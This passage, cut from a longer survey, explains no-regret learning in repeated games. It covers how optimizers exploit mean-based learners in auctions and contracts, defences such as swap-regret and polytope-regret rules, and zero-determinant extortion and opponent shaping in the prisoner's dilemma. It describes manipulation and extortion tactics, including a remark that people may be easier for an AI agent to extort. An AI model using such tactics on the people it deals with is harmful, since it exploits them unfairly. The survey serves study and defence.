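| Always swerve | Learner swerves, opponent does anything | Go straight | 1 | 4 |
| Always go straight | Learner goes straight, opponent does anything | Swerve | 4 | 1 |
| No swap regret | Learner best-responds to the opponent's mixed strategy, and averages of such outcomes | Go straight | 1 | 4 |

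All rules without swap regret have the same menu, except in degenerate games, such as those in which the learner has two identical actions. The menu consists of every outcome in which the opponent plays some mixed strategy and the learner best-responds, along with all averages of these outcomes. Every other no-regret rule's menu contains all of it, because any opponent can repeat a mixed strategy until the learner finds a best response. So which rule without swap regret an agent uses makes no difference in the long run, and no stricter kind of regret could shrink the menu further.

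One learning rule Pareto-dominates another if the learner earns at least as much with it against every possible opponent, and strictly more against some. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no rule dominates one without swap regret, so these rules are Pareto-optimal. Exponential weights is not always Pareto-optimal. The proof uses a game in which the opponent chooses N or Y, and the learner's payoffs are these:

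| Learner's action | against N | against Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | −1/2 | 1/2 |

For the first half of the series, the opponent plays Y two-thirds of the time. The learner can play C, which averages 1/6, as much as B and more than A. The opponent then plays N every round. B now has the best overall record, because the learner's totals still include the earlier rounds with Y, so the learner plays B and loses 1/6 each time. It finishes with an average of 0, no more than it could have guaranteed itself. If it had played A whenever it played B, it would have averaged 1/12. A rule without swap regret would detect that B was losing in the rounds where the learner used it.

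Pareto-optimality is a fairly weak recommendation, however, because infinitely many rules are Pareto-optimal. One way to get such a rule is to start with the no-swap-regret menu and add any outcomes that leave the learner without external regret and above its security value. A learner that guesses at its opponent's payoffs might do this to allow an outcome that both sides would like. Even a rule that ignores the opponent can be Pareto-optimal. In Chicken, the learner's favourite outcome is to go straight while the other driver swerves, and a further theorem by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues implies that always going straight is Pareto-optimal for the learner.

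Neither rule dominates the other, because each does better against some opponents. Against an opponent with the usual payoffs, the driver who never swerves earns 4 and the learner without swap regret earns 1. Against an opponent who only wants crashes, the driver who never swerves earns 0. The learner averages 2, because the opponent has to swerve half the time to keep the learner going straight. Someone who doesn't know which opponent to expect can't use Pareto-optimality to choose between the two rules.

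### What the guarantee leaves out

In Chicken, capping the opponent's payoff at its Stackelberg value does not reduce what the opponent can get, and a no-regret learner can soon behave like a driver who always yields. Suppose a learner uses exponential weights for 10,000 rounds against a driver who always goes straight. With two actions and payoffs up to 4, its regret is at most 0.067 per round. Each time the learner goes straight, it gives up the 1 it would have earned by swerving, so it goes straight in at most 6.7% of rounds in expectation. The opponent's expected average payoff is therefore at least 3.73. A lower learning error worsens the learner's share because the learner gives way sooner.

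No better algorithm can fix this within the theory. The learner can't stop its opponent from always going straight, so every menu contains an outcome in which the opponent does. A learner that responds by crashing has external regret, so every no-regret rule must give way.

The guarantee can also take a long time to bind. Hartline gives a game in which the learner has almost nothing at stake and the optimizer has a lot. Here is a version with the optimizer choosing the row, the learner choosing the column, and all payoffs in dollars:

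| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0 because the learner's best response to Up is Right, which earns it a cent. But each time the learner plays Left instead, it loses only a cent while the optimizer gains a dollar. So if the learner tolerates a regret of r dollars a round, the optimizer can earn up to 100r dollars a round.

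Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, tuned for 28,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, and the optimizer always plays Up. The learner plays Left half the time at first and a fifth of the time by the end. Its regret is only a third of a cent a round, which is very good by the usual standard, yet the optimizer averages about 34 cents a round over the whole series. Hartline's bound guarantees that the optimizer will be held to 10 cents a round only after about 2.8 million rounds.

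This is partly a fault of regret as a measure. In their 2025 paper, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that swap regret scales with the learner's payoffs, but the optimizer's opportunity to gain doesn't. They propose measuring how far the record of play can stray from the no-swap-regret menu. Keeping that distance small limits the optimizer's gain, however little the learner has at stake. They also construct efficient rules under which the optimizer's total gain above its Stackelberg value grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Slow convergence is therefore a problem for agents that use standard rules, but a designer who anticipates it can use one of these rules instead.

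The theorems also depend on the form of the game. In games with private information or several moves in sequence, protection requires guarantees against stronger versions of swap regret. An optimizer facing several learners can sometimes manipulate them jointly, even if none of them has swap regret.

Budgets cause a different difficulty because they link the rounds. For example, an agent might be able to afford only 500 purchases over 1,000 rounds, where each purchase in the first half earns $1 and each in the second half will earn either $2 or nothing. If it buys x items early, it falls x dollars short of the best possible total in the first case and 500 − x short in the second. Even the safest choice, 250, leaves it $250 short in both cases, and the loss per round stays the same if the number of rounds and the budget grow in proportion. Fikioris and colleagues note that no learner with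 a budget can have vanishing regret against every sequence, so the usual way of guaranteeing protection is unavailable.

They show that a learning rule can still provide much of the desired protection. Their rule never exceeds its budget, and it limits any optimizer to the Stackelberg value of the budgeted game, plus an amount that shrinks to zero per round. When the optimizer keeps to one mixed strategy for a long stretch, the learner also does about as well as the best response within its budget. However, the rule does not guarantee low regret against an opponent that keeps changing its play, which is the guarantee that made no-regret learning attractive.

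## The view that learning opens an agent to manipulation

On this view, learning is a weakness because a learner that adjusts to past results gives its opponent some control over what it will do next. An opponent that knows the learning rule can work out which history would make the learner play badly later, and then create that history. Researchers who make this case usually count a learner as exploited when the opponent earns more than its Stackelberg value.

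### Mean-based rules

Most standard learning rules have this weakness. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls the class they belong to mean-based. Let T be the number of rounds, and σ(a) the total that action a would have earned so far if played in every round. A rule is γ-mean-based if it plays action a with probability at most γ whenever σ(a) is more than γT below some other action's total. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. For example, with T = 10,000 and γ = 0.02, an action that is more than 200 points behind another has at most a 2% chance of being played next.

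Exponential weights is mean-based, and so is EXP3, its counterpart for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. Follow the perturbed leader, which adds a random bonus to each action's total payoff and plays the action with the highest result, is also mean-based. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) adds UCB and ε-greedy, which are both common in practice. Follow the leader fits the definition too, although an adversary can cause it large regret, so a mean-based rule can still perform badly.

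These rules count every round equally, however long ago it was. An action that has fallen 5,000 points behind may need thousands of good rounds to catch up, and until then the opponent knows the learner will almost never play it.

### A game in which the optimizer beats its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that this can be worth a lot to an optimizer with a game much like the following one. The optimizer picks the row and the learner picks the column, with the optimizer's payoff first:

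| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't get this outcome by committing to a strategy. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right and exactly 0 against Left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

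Now suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 5,000 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the best total. The totals develop like this:

| Rounds played | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Right, once Left falls behind |
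| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

The learner plays Left for the first half and for about 50 rounds after the switch, while the optimizer earns nothing. It then plays Right for the remaining 4,950 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 each time, for a total of 9,900, or 0.99 a round over the whole game.

Mid is the best response to Bottom throughout the second half, but the learner doesn't play it because Mid did so badly in the first half. Mid's overall record only catches up with Right's as the series ends.

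The learner finishes with a total of 0. Always playing Mid or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 4,950, so the learner has no external regret. But its swap regret is large, because the optimizer played Bottom in every round in which the learner played Right. Replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner 4,950, or about half a point per round of the series. A learner without swap regret would have moved to Mid, and the optimizer would have lost 2 a round instead of winning 2.

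The plan works because of the order in which the optimizer plays Top and Bottom. If it had chosen between them by flipping a fair coin each round, it would have used each about equally often but averaged at most 0, whatever the learner did.

A real learning rule is less abrupt than the learner in this example and takes a while to respond to an advantage of 0.01. But if the 0.01 in the matrix is raised to 0.1, the optimizer can get about 0.8 a round even against exponential weights tuned for 100,000 rounds. The optimizer needs to know the learner's payoffs and the length of the series, but it doesn't need to watch the learner or know which mean-based rule it uses.

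Learning rules that are not mean-based can have this weakness too. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a rule has a swap regret of R against some sequence of payoffs, then there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole series. The proof constructs the game to suit the rule's fault, so it doesn't show that the agent will ever play such a game. Some games are safe even for mean-based learners. Rubinstein and Zhao show this for repeated first-price auctions between two bidders, where the higher bidder wins and pays its bid, as long as the item's value to the learner is fixed and publicly known.

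### Selling to a learner

The results are very different when the learner's value changes and only the learner knows it. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item varies randomly between rounds. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and applies a mean-based rule to each record.

In their example, converted here into dollars, the item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $25 a round on average, by charging any of $25, $50 or $100. The item is worth $50 to the buyer on average, so no seller could earn more than that for long from a buyer who is free to walk away.

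The seller instead gives the buyer two options. Bidding $0 gets nothing. Bidding $100 wins the item at a price that the seller sets, which is $0 for the first half of the series and $100 for the second half. The buyer soon learns to bid $100, whatever the item is worth to it. In the second half, its records for the different values develop differently:

- When the item is worth $100, the buyer loses nothing by paying $100, so it keeps buying.
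- When the item is worth $50, it gained $50 on every purchase in the first half and now loses $50 on each. Its record for bidding $100 stays positive until the very end, so it keeps buying.
- When the item is worth $25, it gained $25 on each purchase and now loses $75. The record reaches zero two-thirds of the way through the series, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns about $33 a round, a third more than with the best fixed price. In effect, it charges different prices depending on what the item is worth to the buyer, without knowing that value. The buyer pays an average of $25 per purchase when the item is worth $25, and $50 when it is worth $50 or $100.

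The seller can earn even more by offering more bids. Braverman and colleagues construct an auction in which each bid is free for a time and then overpriced, timed so that the buyer always buys but gains almost nothing, whatever its value for the item. The seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to the full $50. The seller can fix the whole schedule in advance, without knowing how likely each value is.

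Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's schedule would find it obvious that a buyer should stop paying $100 for something worth $50. A buyer in the middle of the series can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary.

A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth. This rules out the auction above but does not fully protect a mean-based buyer. The seller can run a first-price auction whose minimum bid drops from $50 to $25 after a third of the series. When the item is worth $50, the buyer switches to the lower bid at once. When it is worth $100, the buyer keeps bidding $50 to the end because that bid has the better record. The seller earns about $29 a round.

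Braverman and colleagues also describe a learning rule that limits the seller's revenue to what the best fixed price would bring in. For each value the item might have to it, the buyer compares its results both with every fixed bid and with what it would have earned by behaving as it does when the item is worth less to it. In the example, a buyer with a value of $50 would have done better to copy its behaviour at $25 and stop buying two-thirds of the way through. The rule also protects several buyers if they all use it.

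It's hard to say how much of this happens in real markets. Braverman and colleagues cite a study which found that most bids by advertisers on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. They also mention anecdotal evidence that search engines change their reserve prices over time, even when there is only one bidder. Neither shows that the bidders used mean-based rules or that a search engine set prices to manipulate them.

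### When both sides gain

An optimizer can exceed its Stackelberg value without making the learner worse off. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer who pays a worker only when a project succeeds. Their main example, scaled so that a success is worth $120, gives the worker three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to worker | Chance of success |
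|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| Medium | $20 | 50% |
| High | $60 | 100% |

With a fixed contract, the employer can make at most $40 a round. One way to make about that much is to pay slightly over $80 for each success, which is just enough to make high effort worthwhile.

Against a mean-based worker, the employer can offer this contract for half of the series and then pay nothing. When the pay stops, high and medium effort would each have netted the worker about $20 a round so far. High effort now costs the worker $60 a round and medium effort only $20, so the worker switches to medium effort and continues unpaid until the end of the series, when its earlier gains run out. The employer makes $40 a round in the first half and $60 in the second, or $50 on average. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract, and prove that some contract of this form is the employer's best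 plan whenever it pays the worker a share of the project's value and can vary only that share.

The worker in this example ends up with almost nothing. But Guruganesh and colleagues show that in many other contract problems both sides do better than under the best fixed contract, sometimes by a very large factor. A no-swap-regret worker would limit the employer to the best fixed contract, so in these cases the worker is better off with the cruder rule. In the auctions, by contrast, a mean-based buyer can lose almost everything.

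The employer also has to know when the work will end. If the series in the example runs twice as long as planned, the worker stops making any effort halfway through, and an employer who still pays nothing averages only $25 a round. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage the employer can guarantee over a fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the employer's uncertainty about the length grows. They note that all earlier results on manipulating learners assume the optimizer knows the length.

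### Private information

In an ordinary matrix game with a single learner, a learning rule without swap regret prevents the optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value. The guarantee becomes more complicated in a Bayesian game, where the payoffs depend on the learner's private information (its type), such as a buyer's value for an item.

Mansour and colleagues show that even when a learner runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each type, an optimizer that varies its play can still beat its Stackelberg value in some games. The auction with two bids is an example. For a learner with two actions, no external regret implies no swap regret, so the buyer has no swap regret at any of its three values. The seller still earns $33, while a fixed price would bring in $25.

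The one-learner guarantee relies on treating the optimizer's average play against each of the learner's actions as a strategy the optimizer could have committed to. In the auction, the buyer bids $100 in different rounds depending on the item's value. The average price in those rounds is $25 when the item is worth $25 and $50 when it is worth $50, so no single commitment by the seller matches both.

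Mansour and colleagues therefore consider complete plans, which specify an action for every type. With two bids and three values, the buyer has eight plans. Its plan for the first two-thirds of the auction is to buy at every value. For the last third, when the price is always $100, its plan is to buy if the item is worth at least $50. Switching to a plan of buying only when the item is worth $100 would have saved the buyer $50 in a quarter of those later rounds, or about $4 a round over the whole auction. Comparing plans reveals this loss, which the records for separate values don't show.

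Polytope swap regret is how much the learner could have gained by replacing each plan with another wherever it used that plan. When a learner randomises, its behaviour may be describable as a mixture of plans in several ways. For example, if a learner has two types and plays each of two actions half the time for both, it could be mixing plans that choose the same action for both types or plans that choose opposite actions. The measure uses whichever description gives the least regret.

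A learner with low polytope swap regret keeps the optimizer from getting more than its Stackelberg value in any Bayesian game. Mansour and colleagues construct a rule that achieves this, but its running time grows with the number of plans, which is ten billion for ten actions and ten types. For cases with many types, they analyse two faster methods, one of which uses a separate rule for each type. Both set weaker limits on the optimizer's payoff.

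Rubinstein and Zhao later proved that low polytope swap regret is also necessary for full protection, provided that no type is vanishingly rare. If a rule does not keep this regret low in one game, an optimizer can exploit it in some other game. As in the result for ordinary games, the proof constructs this second game, which may give the optimizer more actions than the first.

### Games with several moves

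Poker and bargaining involve a series of decisions within each round. A complete plan specifies what the player will do in every situation it might face, so a bargainer with only twenty yes-or-no decisions has over a million plans. A rule that evaluates each one separately soon becomes impractical.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called profile swap regret. It depends only on the average record of play, which takes far less space to store than a list of plans. A breakdown expresses this record as a weighted average of pairs, each with one strategy for the learner and one for the optimizer. The regret of a breakdown is what the learner would gain by switching to a best response in every pair. Profile swap regret is the lowest regret of any breakdown.

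If this regret is zero, the series had the same average result as a mixture of rounds in which the optimizer committed to a strategy and the learner best-responded, so the optimizer can't have averaged more than its Stackelberg value. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that keeping this regret low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in both Bayesian and sequential games. They also construct a learning rule that keeps it low, and the rule's running time grows only moderately with the size of the game.

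The rule requires observing the optimizer's moves. For a learner that sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned, polytope swap regret is again the right test. Auditing is also difficult because calculating the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. An owner could run the protective rule but might be unable to tell from another agent's logs how much profile swap regret that agent had.

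### Several learners at once

A marketplace owner may face many sellers who each run their own pricing algorithm. Collina and colleagues ask whether learners that are individually protected are also protected as a group. They test for non-manipulability, which means that the optimizer cannot gain by varying its play.

In their counterexample, two learners each try to match the optimizer's choice of 0 or 1, while the optimizer wants the learners to choose differently from each other. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret rule and see the same history, so they play 1 with the same probability p. They draw independently, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2.

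If the optimizer flips a fair coin every round to choose between 0 and 1, one number gets ahead by chance. After 10,000 rounds, the gap between their counts averages about 80. Both learners then lean towards the more frequent number and agree more often. If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, the counts stay level and the learners disagree almost half the time. No fixed mixed strategy does as well for the optimizer, even though neither learner has swap regret.

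The gain in this example is small. The proof guarantees only about 0.00001 a round, and a rough calculation for the fair coin puts it closer to 0.014. The example shows that a guarantee for each learner doesn't imply one for the group, but it doesn't show that groups of learners are easy to exploit.

Learners that shared secret random numbers could act as a single player and use the one-learner methods. Competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share. Collina and colleagues show that joint protection is possible without it. They aim to keep the average record of play close to a target set, which consists of outcomes in which the optimizer plays a fixed mixed strategy and the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, along with all averages of such outcomes. Their method works as follows:

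1. Each learner uses the public history to calculate how far, and in what direction, play has strayed from the target so far.
2. It sets up an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs, and the optimizer's payoff is higher the further it pushes play in that direction.
3. All the learners compute the same Nash equilibrium of this game, and each plays its own part.

The optimizer's equilibrium strategy is already its best way to move play away from the target, so its actual move can't do so more effectively. The distance from the target is at most √(2/T) after T rounds, or about 0.014 after 10,000. With a further step, an optimizer that repeats one fixed strategy can reach any of the equilibrium outcomes used to build the target set. An average of these outcomes can't be worth more to the optimizer than the best one, so it gains nothing from a more complicated plan.

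The method requires each learner to know the others' payoffs and to trust them to follow it. Collina and colleagues add a safeguard in case a learner deviates. Each learner compares its earnings with what it would expect if everyone cooperates, and switches permanently to an ordinary no-swap-regret rule if the difference is too large to be chance. After switching, it keeps its individual protection.

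Joint protection doesn't necessarily reduce the optimizer's earnings. In the matching game it would raise them from about 1/2 to 1 per round. When the optimizer flips a fair coin, the learners are also in equilibrium if one always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, so they always disagree. Each learner still matches the optimizer half the time, so neither is worse off, and both gain an opponent whose best strategy is simple.

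The method's larger problem is that it must compute a new Nash equilibrium every round, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can find one in every game. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Their proof starts with any two-player game, played by two learners, and adds an optimizer whose moves don't affect them. The optimizer can either do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or choose an action whose payoff equals what one of the learners would gain by switching to a particular action.

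Whenever the two learners are away from equilibrium, one of them would gain by switching, and the optimizer can collect that gain. If the learners keep the optimizer's average gain close to 0, they must be close to equilibrium in most rounds. Running them and picking a round at random would then usually give an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Fast learning rules that gave joint protection in every game would therefore provide a fast way to compute Nash equilibria.

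The result rules out an efficient method that works for all games, but efficient methods may still exist for particular kinds of games. For example, researchers have found efficient rules that protect several learning bidders at once in repeated auctions of a single item.

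## Extortion and shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner is hard to exploit but can't sustain cooperation. To do better, an agent has to consider how its move in this round affects the opponent's moves in later ones. Such an agent will cooperate if the opponent makes cooperation more rewarding than defection, and a shrewd opponent can do this while leaving the agent only a very small gain.

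Exploitation here mostly means accepting an unfair share. The agent still earns at least its security value of 1, and it can't improve its payoff unless the opponent changes strategy. In some experiments, however, opponents have pushed learning agents below their security value.

### Zero-determinant strategies

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can force such a bargain with a strategy that depends only on the last round. The player cooperates with probability p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) or p(DD), depending on both players' last moves, with its own move written first. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, has the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0. Press and Dyson also proved that an opponent gains no advantage from a longer memory.

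Their proof uses determinants, which is why they call these strategies zero-determinant, but there is a shorter way to see the result. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After each round, compare the player's probability of cooperating next with the move it has just made. The difference is p − 1 if it cooperated and p if it defected. On average, these differences add up to the gap between the player's first and last moves, which is at most 1, so over a long series the average difference per round shrinks to zero. If f(CC), f(CD), f(DC) and f(DD) are the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, then

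f(CC) × (p(CC) − 1) + f(CD) × (p(CD) − 1) + f(DC) × p(DC) + f(DD) × p(DD) = 0

Only the player chooses the four differences, although the opponent can influence the frequencies. Suppose the player chooses them so that, in every outcome, the difference equals a × (own payoff) + b × (opponent's payoff) + c. The equation then becomes aX + bY + c = 0, where X is the player's long-run average payoff and Y is the opponent's. The player has enforced a linear relation between the two averages without the opponent's consent.

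One such strategy fixes the opponent's payoff. With probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, the differences are −1/3, −1, 2/3 and 1/3. Subtracting the opponent's payoff in each outcome from 2 and dividing by 3 gives the same four numbers, so the opponent averages exactly 2 whatever it does. Press and Dyson show that a player can hold its opponent to any average from 1 to 3, but can't fix its own average.

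### An extortion strategy with factor 3

An extortion strategy fixes the ratio between the players' surpluses, meaning what each earns above the 1 it would get from mutual defection. To claim three times the opponent's surplus, a player makes each difference proportional to its own surplus minus three times the opponent's. Dividing by 26 turns the results into workable probabilities:

| Last round (own move first) | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own − 3 × opponent's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating next |
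|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same ratio. The strategy looks fairly ordinary in play. It usually returns cooperation, sometimes forgives a defection, and never cooperates right after both players have defected.

If the opponent always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. The extortioner moves from CC to DC with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so CC takes up 7/11 of the rounds and DC the other 4/11. The opponent earns 3 × 7/11, which is 21/11 or about 1.91. The extortioner earns 41/11, or about 3.73. For an opponent that cooperates at random with a fixed frequency, the averages are:

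| Opponent cooperates | Opponent's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of the time | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% of the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% of the time | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The opponent gains from every increase in its own cooperation, and the extortioner gains three times as much. An opponent that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff will therefore tend towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, small self-interested adjustments led the opponent to its best available payoff of 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

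Higher factors bring the extortioner's payoff closer to 13/3 (about 4.33), the most it could get from any opponent that insists on at least 1. But they also bring the opponent's best payoff closer to 1, so the opponent has less reason to cooperate.

The opponent's best response depends on whether the extortioner might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if it might bring a better offer. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing only lowers the opponent's own payoff.

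### Extortioners among their own kind

When two extortioners with factor 3 meet, each player's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. They end up defecting and earn 1 each. An extortioner does no better against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average payoffs equal.

Extortion has a serious weakness in a population where successful strategies spread. In a large population of extortioners, players earn 1 a round in almost every encounter. A rare newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.91 a round, so others will copy it, even though it earns less than its partner in every encounter. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) summarises earlier work in which this process can eventually lead to "generous" strategies, which also enforce a linear relation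 between the two players' payoffs but never earn their users more than their partners. To succeed, an extortioner has to stick to its strategy or change it more slowly than the other players change theirs.

Extortion may also work for players that can tell who they are facing. *The Art of War* cites a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin in which some zero-determinant strategies did very well. It also cites Adami and Hintze's finding that such strategies are generally unstable under evolution but can be effective if players identify their opponents. A program that could recognise its own copies might cooperate with them and extort everyone else.

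### Extortion against people

Hilbe and colleagues tested these strategies on 60 people, recruited from a first-year biology course, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The participants didn't know how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Thirty faced one of two extortionate programs, with a factor of 3 or 1.5, and the other thirty faced one of two generous programs. All four programs gave people a financial reason to cooperate in every round.

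The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. The extortionate program with factor 3 averaged 19.2 cents a round, while the most generous program averaged 23.7. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

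Against the stronger extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Participants in this group earned about 13 cents a round, when full cooperation should have earned them about 19. Hilbe and colleagues were not convinced that people simply lacked the time to learn that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were equally complex and people did learn to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

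A later experiment limits this result. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since there is little point in punishing a program that won't change. It also suggests that people may be easier for an AI agent to extort if they believe its strategy is fixed.

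People also try extortion themselves. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down. Power over a partner also helps extortioners. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. The 13 such players who became extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who didn't and 16.1 for the extortioners' partners.

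### Learning to influence a learner

A zero-determinant strategy stays fixed while the opponent learns. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents improve by trial and error, have studied agents that also learn how to influence other learners, which they call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) established the field by introducing LOLA, a method designed for agents that improve by small steps.

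Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁, treating the opponent as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take such a step, and adds a term for its own influence on that step:

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ mean the rate of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η set the two agents' step sizes. The last term multiplies ∇₂V₁, which is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's strategy, by ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is how a change in agent 1's strategy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

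Suppose θ₁ is a single number for how reliably agent 1 returns cooperation, and θ₂ is how often agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, so the first effect is positive. Agent 2 has more to gain from cooperating when agent 1 reliably returns it, so the second is also positive. The extra term therefore pushes agent 1 towards returning cooperation, even if defecting would give it a higher immediate reward.

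In 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this result surprised the researchers.

The basic version of LOLA needs access to the opponent's parameters, and LOLA agents cooperated less reliably when they had to estimate these from the opponent's behaviour. LOLA also looks only one step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns to shape an opponent over 100 episodes. In each episode, M-FOS picks a strategy and plays it against the opponent, which then updates its own. Training rewards M-FOS for its total payoff over all the episodes, so it can learn to accept lower payoffs early in exchange for higher ones later. It needs no model of how the opponent learns, though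 in the simple matrix games it had access to both players' latest strategies.

Both groups used a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Adding 3 to each makes them easier to compare with the others here: mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The first three rows come from Foerster and colleagues and the rest from Lu and colleagues:

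| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| M-FOS and naive | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, although LOLA takes the larger share. Against M-FOS, the naive learner gets less than the payoff of 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. No extortion strategy could push an opponent below that payoff if the opponent had found its best response. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then switches back and forth between extortion and plain defection. The learner changes its strategy only a little after each episode, so M-FOS profits before the learner adapts.

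Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with an opponent that had access to M-FOS's next strategy and played a near-best response to it. Against this faster opponent, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged 2.29. So adapting quickly would protect a learner's security value but not its share of the surplus.

The result against LOLA is less secure because it depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues used two training methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the most successful strategies, M-FOS beat LOLA by the margin in the table. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the two agents cooperated and earned almost the same. Foerster and colleagues had earlier found no gain from a "second-order" LOLA agent that anticipates a LOLA opponent's learning step, but they warned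 that an attacker using a broader search might succeed.

### When two shapers meet

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. The false assumption did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but led to frequent crashes in Chicken. In the version Lu and colleagues used, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains only 1. LOLA agents tended to go straight to make the other driver give way, which earned them 0.94 against naive learners. Against each other they averaged −85.96, which means they crashed about 86% of the time.

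*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) had already traced LOLA's failures to the same problem, in which agents press ahead and expect their opponents to comply. A shaper that trains against a learner that always yields learns the wrong behaviour for meeting another shaper.

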